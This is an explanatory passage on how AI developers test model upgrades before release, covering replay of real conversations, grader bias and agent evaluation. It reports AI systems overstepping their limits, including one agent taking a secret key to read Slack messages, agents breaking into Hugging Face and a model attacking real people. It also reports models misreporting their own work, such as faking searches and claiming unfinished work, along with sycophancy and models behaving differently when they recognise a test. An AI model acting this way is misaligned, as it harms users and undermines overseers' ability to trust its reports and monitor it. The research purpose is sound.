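On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score highly. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and safe, and OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

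OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented figures show how two harmless-looking changes can combine badly:

| | Main signal | User ratings | Score if ratings count for 20% | Score if ratings count for 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

If one change gives the ratings a weight of 20%, training still favours the frank answer, but if another change raises the weight to 30%, training favours flattery. ECMWF adds its packages of changes one at a time partly to catch such interactions, but this works only if a test measures the quality that gets worse.

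OpenAI had no such test. Its offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, generally looked good, but none of those in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users given the candidate seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each candidate before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

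OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and specialists' vague unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". NCEP's managers had also overruled specialists when they promoted the 2017 GFS, but the National Hurricane Center had given them a measurement of the loss to weigh against the gains.

The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Since OpenAI had also used ratings in training, the candidate had in effect been trained for part of the test, much as the first learned weather models were trained on squared error and then scored well on it. A larger A/B test would have measured the same preference more precisely. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

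By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Going back was easier than it would be for ECMWF, because an old language model doesn't have to process missed observations before it can be used again.

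OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some candidate models early.

OpenAI had not announced this update in advance, so its last promise was to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. There is some evidence of change, since an October 2026 update to two smaller models had its own safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

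### Replacing GPT-4o without an overlap

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and at the same time removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the old models, and others missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the component that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer each question had also failed for part of the first day, which made the new model seem less capable.

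Within about a day, Altman said paying users would get GPT-4o back and acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated how much some people valued it. Companies using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API had never lost access.

The protest did not prove that GPT-4o was the better model, since some people may have missed the agreeableness that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. But an overlap between the two models would have given users time to adjust their instructions and habits, and let OpenAI repair the faulty component while people still had an alternative. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

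### Fixed versions and retirement notices

Business customers usually have more control because they use models through an application programming interface (API), where developers offer fixed versions, often with a date in the name. A request to "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" goes to that version, while "gpt-4o" can later point to a newer one. A customer that uses the dated name can do its own shadow run by sending each request to both the dated version and the newer one.

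A customer can run the old and new versions in parallel only until the developer switches off the old one. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 Preview from its API. Google's cloud service listed a retirement date for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after that version's release. These periods vary by model and service, so a customer has to check the notice for the version it uses.

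Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement may be enough time to find cases where the old and new versions disagree, but not to learn which version was right. Suppose an insurer runs 200 claims a day through both versions, and they differ in an important way on 1% of them. In 60 days it collects 120 such claims, which its staff can review. But if it takes six months to learn from appeals which decisions were right, the old version will be retired before the first results arrive. The insurer would do better to start its comparison when the new version comes out rather than wait for the retirement notice.

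In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as it exists. The company could therefore bring an old version back, but the promise doesn't give customers a right to use it.

### When a fixed version changes

A model can behave differently even when its name and parameters stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models perform worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

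- A routing error sent requests to servers set up for a different length of text. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and of Sonnet 4 for about a week.
- A compiler fault affected the selection of words in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a status notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor and requires strict equivalence between them, but it still missed the faults. Its tests did not register the loss because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations.

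Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in more places and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). ECMWF's requirement of bit-identical output is designed to catch this kind of fault, but it is hard to apply to a language model that runs on different processors and normally chooses its words partly at random.

Users met a similar mixture of faults in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model:

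| Change | Started | Ended | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | A fault kept deleting it, so the model became forgetful |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The deletion fault had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. InfoQ (2026) adds that many staff were using different versions from customers. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code more readily and research it less. Anthropic's explanation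 supports many of the symptoms she reported, though not every claim she made.

The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal tests before Anthropic ran a broader set, in which one test showed a 3% drop. Small drops are as hard to establish in AI models as in weather forecasting. Suppose a model solves 70% of its tasks before a change and 67% after it. If the two versions attempt different tasks, each must attempt about 1,800 for the drop to be significant at the 95% level. If both attempt the same tasks, and the change breaks 5% of them and fixes 2%, about 300 tasks are enough.

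Anthropic had also introduced the instruction on the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who noticed a difference could not easily tell which change had caused it. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the public version. It will gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a "soak period" in which the new version runs for a while so that slower faults can appear. The 2026 faults did not affect customers who used Claude through the API, because they supply their own instructions and software.

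### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

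Little is known about what officials do with a model during those 30 days. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November. The public therefore can't tell whether officials compare a candidate with the incumbent, what result would worry them, or whether the developer may keep changing the model after they test it.

State laws are more specific about which upgrades count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, so they have some freedom to set the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely and appears to treat upgrades the same way.

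Under such a rule, OpenAI might not have reported the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which it had expected to be a fairly subtle update. The California law also focuses on catastrophic risks and does not require a developer to show that an upgrade still does what customers relied on the old version to do.

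## Replaying real conversations through a candidate model

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI used on Astra's coding tasks, is the company's pre-release test most similar to a weather centre's replay. OpenAI takes real conversations that people had with the incumbent, has the candidate write the next reply in each, and counts the bad replies. It uses the counts to forecast how often the candidate will misbehave in use, and can check the forecasts after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on four models from the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

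### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the incumbent. Software first removes names and other identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the incumbent's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
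5. For each kind of misbehaviour, another model grades the replies using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
6. After the release, researchers apply the same graders to the candidate's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user discussed a tax form with the incumbent and then asked it to look up an income threshold. The candidate receives the conversation up to that request, including the incumbent's earlier replies, and answers only the request. The simulation stops there, so it doesn't cover how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their estimates did not improve much.

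Because the sample is random, the candidate model's failure rate on it can estimate its failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests can't provide this estimate directly because they are built from conversations that earlier models handled badly.

### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's use and showed how that model behaved in practice. All 1.3 million came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. Many high-stakes uses run through the enterprise service or the API, so the main study provides no direct evidence about them.

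The researchers forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing search results and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

For nine of the harmful-content categories, the researchers could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts across three launches, which gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

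Part of that gap comes from one category, extremism. Challenging Prompts recorded no extremist content from any of the models, so it wrongly predicted no change in extremism at each of the three launches. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons where the rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

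The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of the behaviours are nearly 100 times as common as others, so even a forecast that only distinguished common behaviours from rare ones would have a fairly high correlation.

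The audit in step 4 has had one success so far. GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's launch, the audit found this behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed. The audit is much less likely to find rare faults, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

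### What they got wrong

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
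| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. The forecasts for emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs are worrying because these are the two tracked categories closest to the sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. The simulation predicted that both would become slightly less common, but both became more common.

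Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers chose two baselines for the simulation to beat. One was an estimate from Challenging Prompts. The other was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, similar to the persistence baseline in the Met Office's index.

The researchers scored each forecast with a penalty. If p is the forecast share of bad replies and q is the real share, the penalty is

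−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals q. Errors on common behaviours count for much more than errors on rare ones. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the forecast for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, but the error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the total.

The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have had the lower average penalty if fabricated facts were excluded. It did well on lying about tools, and excluding that behaviour would have made its average penalty much higher than that of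 the no-change assumption.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made the no-change assumption hard to beat. The simulation's forecast was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. The researchers consider the large changes the most important for a release decision. Dividing the results this way favours the simulation, though, because the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold for every behaviour in the first group. A developer also can't know before the release which group a behaviour will fall into.

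### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the results. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts in the table were therefore made blind, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

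The researchers then found two mistakes in their baselines. One was an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The other was a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting them made the simulation look worse, and Williams and colleagues report all three stages:

| Stage | Against the no-change assumption | Against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
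| 6 March, before the release | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | Better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The last p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either baseline.

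### An unrealistic test or outdated conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because the test differs from real use, for example in how its tools behave. It can also be wrong because people's conversations with the candidate differ from the old ones in the sample. Williams and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own conversations. Call the original forecast F, the rate from this second simulation S, and the rate in real use P. Then

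P / F = (P / S) × (S / F)

P / S measures the effect of an unrealistic test, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ. S / F measures the effect of outdated conversations, because only the conversations differ. The two errors can cancel out. If P is 12, S is 6 and F is 12, the forecast is exactly right, but only because P is twice S and S is half of F.

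The largest errors came mainly from the unrealistic test. With a perfectly realistic test, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the test must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the candidate's replies differently from ChatGPT's software, and they say they have since fixed this. ECMWF checks for this kind of difference by requiring the e-suite's output to match the research version's exactly. OpenAI can't require identical replies, but before a release it can run the incumbent on the incumbent's own conversations and check whether the simulation reproduces the known rates.

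The effect of outdated conversations corresponds to the bracketed term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's equation, the error that arises because promoting the candidate changes the situations in which it is used. OpenAI could estimate this error after the release, and it was fairly small for these behaviours. The result covers only single replies and an upgrade between two similar models. Users might send quite different requests to a candidate with new abilities.

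Rates of misbehaviour also vary while the same model stays in use. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to its system prompts may explain some of it. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

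### Agents and simulated tools

An AI agent is harder to test this way because it also reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files and services it used may have changed by the time of the test. Researchers also can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, where it might leak or delete the data the test is supposed to protect.

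Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5, then the candidate, redo the last turn of each. Whenever GPT-5.5 used a tool, GPT-5.4 supplied the result. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 four aids:

- the record of the original task, including any temporary failures;
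- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier commands and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also GPT-5.4, then had to pick the real version of each last turn over the simulated one. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of the aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

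The researchers improved the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's, so the test became harder as the simulation got better. But the result shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference. A more capable model, including the candidate itself, might be able to.

As a further check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks. Its simulated rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margins of error of the real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but neither the study nor OpenAI's announcement compares this prediction with what GPT-5.5 did after its release.

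OpenAI had both Astra, the candidate, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the incumbent, redo the last turn of 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications appeared twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

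If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 tests. The comparison is also more reliable than a forecast of the real rate, because both models worked with simulated tools, so some of the simulation's faults should affect both and cancel out.

However, the monitor looked for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. Part of the fall in flags may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more broadly that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening in tests before release. Astra also received more flags than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials.

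### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Replay may have another advantage over tests that researchers write. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. "Metagaming" in the table means reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model.

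| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the exchange as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 correctly identified every example from SWE-Bench, a common programming benchmark, as a test. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

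This experiment was an easy case for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and an agent may also notice that its tools are simulated. In the Codex test, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that several models produced the original traffic, so its rate is not directly comparable with the other two. In the tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

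Tests built from scratch often put the model in an invented scenario. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. The researchers also examined how well the models could tell such tests from real use.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. If a model rarely mentions a test in its reasoning, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. The first measure in the table is more informative because it comes from asking the model directly.

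Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness with tools that read its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its test conversations with Mythos 5.2, and 36% with Opus 5.5, that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Without this, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

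A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through their software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. By the same reasoning, OpenAI shouldn't dismiss a severe flag in a replay just because the candidate noticed the simulation.

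### Replay by outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study because its conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the estimates differed from the real rates of misbehavior by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

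That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but WildChat is much less useful for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with tools and long tasks as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations in its WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

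Outside auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for behaviours such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. However, the judge was an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge may have favoured OpenAI's other models. The rankings may also agree because both methods measure general quality more than dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll could check forecasts based on WildChat against real use only for OpenAI's models.

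All these tests of replay come from OpenAI's own staff. Williams and colleagues urge other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour, but it is unclear whether any have. WildChat consists of ordinary chats, so it doesn't make up for the missing enterprise and API traffic. A business that keeps its own records could replay them through a candidate. It would have to write its own instructions for the graders and check that they work, because OpenAI's 20 categories don't include mistakes such as wrongly rejecting an insurance claim.

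## What a shadow run cannot show about a language model or an agent

A business that replays its own records through a candidate model soon has thousands of new answers to grade. If a customer asks for help wording a complaint, no later observation shows which model wrote the better letter, whereas a weather centre can check a forecast against the temperature it later measures. Language models and agents differ from weather models in other ways, and the available remedies are only partial.

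### Answers with nothing to score them against

Many teams rely on people to mark the answers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of the working agents studied depended mainly on human evaluation. But reviewers are slow and often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The two reviewers whose verdicts were kept agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs.

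Developers leave much of the grading to other models. In OpenAI's study of Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking grade replies from the GPT-5 series before and after release. A forecast that matches the later count shows that the grader was consistent, but not that it was right. If the grader misses some kind of deception, both the forecast and the later count will be too low. Weather centres have a similar problem when they score a forecast against their own analysis.

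There is good evidence that some models grade their own family's work too generously. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with instructions that software can check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer broke an instruction, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it if they or a related model had written it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

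Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of models. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how the graders judged each family's answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the grader from the same family than from the other three.

Confusion may explain some of a grader's apparent favouritism towards its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the grader had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. The grader often preferred that answer too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though some bias remained. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, revealed no strong bias towards models from the grader's own family, except when one Gemini model graded alone.

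When a business compares an incumbent model with a candidate, a confused grader makes the comparison less precise, whereas a biased grader favors one of the models. If both models belong to the grader's family, much of the bias may cancel out. The risk is greater when the business is considering switching developers and uses its current model as the grader.

Graders have other biases that can favour one version. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve graders chose the longer answer more often than people did, so a candidate could gain by writing more. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of two answers changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Testers can show each pair in both orders and use graders from several families. Pombal and colleagues found that such panels reduce self-preference without removing it, but in Mikhailov and colleagues'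 tests a panel's majority vote matched human preferences no better than the best single grader. Asking a grader to explain its verdict is also a weak check, because graders often gave reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with them.

### Correcting the grader's marks

A better remedy is to have people mark a sample and use it to measure the grader's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain the calculation. Let a be the share of right answers that the grader passes and b the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share θ of all answers is right, the grader will pass

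p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

If the grader passes 90% of right answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones and passes 78% of all answers, the corrected score is 80%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the human sample. If that sample has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, however many answers the grader marks.

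It is tempting to measure the grader's errors on the incumbent's answers and use the same correction for the candidate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse the result. In this invented example, the candidate's wrong answers are more persuasive than the incumbent's:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that are right | 80% | 78% |
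| Right answers that the grader passes | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 30% | 50% |
| All answers that the grader passes | 78% | 81% |
| Score after the incumbent's correction | 80% | 85% |

The candidate is slightly worse, but the grader makes it look 3 points better, and the correction increases that apparent lead to 5 points. Fiedler found a similar reversal with real models on a set of biology questions. People therefore need to mark samples from both versions, and the method still assumes that these reviewers can agree on which answers are right.

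### When the candidate takes a different action

An agent's choices also change what happens next. Suppose a customer tells a shop that it has charged her $80 twice. The incumbent handles the case in four steps, and the candidate later works from the record of those steps.

| Step | Incumbent, as recorded | Candidate | Does the record show the result of the candidate's action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
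| 1 | Opens the account and finds two charges | Does the same | Yes |
| 2 | Refunds $80 | Asks the bank whether the second charge is final | No, because nobody asked the bank |
| 3 | Emails the customer about the refund | Depends on the bank's reply | No |
| 4 | Closes the case | Unknown | No |

If the second charge was only provisional, the bank may cancel it, in which case the incumbent has given away $80. If the charge was final, the candidate has made the customer wait unnecessarily. The tester can't tell from the record which system made the better choice. The tester also can't give the candidate the recorded result of the incumbent's refund, because that would tell the candidate it had made a refund when it had not.

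The tester could instead show the candidate the incumbent's history at every step and ask what it would do next. This tests four separate decisions, but the candidate makes the last two in a situation it would not have created.

A new agent can quickly diverge from a recorded run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through recorded tasks, rebuilt their files and let a different model continue. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three-quarters of the time. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied, compared with 34% to 39% after a later switch. Both models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, so stronger models may behave differently.

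In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out how much a tester can still learn from the records. If the candidate would have acted exactly as the incumbent did, and nothing else has changed, the recorded outcome still applies. Once the candidate acts differently and continues from there, the tester needs similar recorded cases or a new run from a saved copy of the situation. Without either, the tester can only calculate the best and worst possible results.

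Those limits on the candidate's harm rate can be very wide. Suppose the candidate follows the record in 700 of 1,000 tasks, and seven of those 700 ended in harm. The candidate's harm rate is 0.7% if none of the other 300 would have caused harm, and 30.7% if all of them would have.

New runs from saved copies narrow the range of possible results. Zhao and colleagues tested two filters that refuse an agent's risky commands and let it try something else. The records alone could not show whether either filter was acceptable. Rerunning only the tasks in which a filter had stepped in led to the same decisions about the filters as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. The reduction in calls would be smaller for a new model that departs from the recorded actions in most tasks.

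Saving a good enough copy is also difficult. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agent's recorded code, unchanged, from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 runs passed all their checks, but 68 did when they also reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time on a login, but four runs left different data in the apps.

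A more modest method is to replay only part of a run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays some recorded steps from a past failure and runs the others live with new code, so developers can check that a repaired tool now blocks the dangerous action. The tests gave the right result for all six failures tried. These tests suit known incidents but won't show what a new model might do instead.

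### Why live tools are not the answer

The test would no longer be a shadow run if the candidate had the same live tools as the incumbent, though this would avoid the reconstruction. In the refund example, both agents might send the customer $80. The candidate could also change the account while the incumbent was working on it, which would spoil the comparison.

The candidate could also do damage outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were being evaluated.

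Letting the agent read but not write is safer, but it can still cause harm. A web search can send a customer's private details to another company, and opening a single-use link can stop the customer from using it. Simulated tools avoid these risks, but Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps the simulator less when the candidate takes a very different path. A business can also build a separate copy of its systems, with invented customers and money, so that the candidate can finish the task, but the tester still has to guess how the bank and the customer would have responded.

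### Disagreement is not error

Two runs of the same model can differ. As a control, Gonuguntla also let each model continue its own recorded run. One departed from the record at least 90% of the time, and the other about half the time. Geer's experiment with rounding was a similar control for weather forecasts. Testers should run the incumbent against itself before treating a difference between it and the candidate as important.

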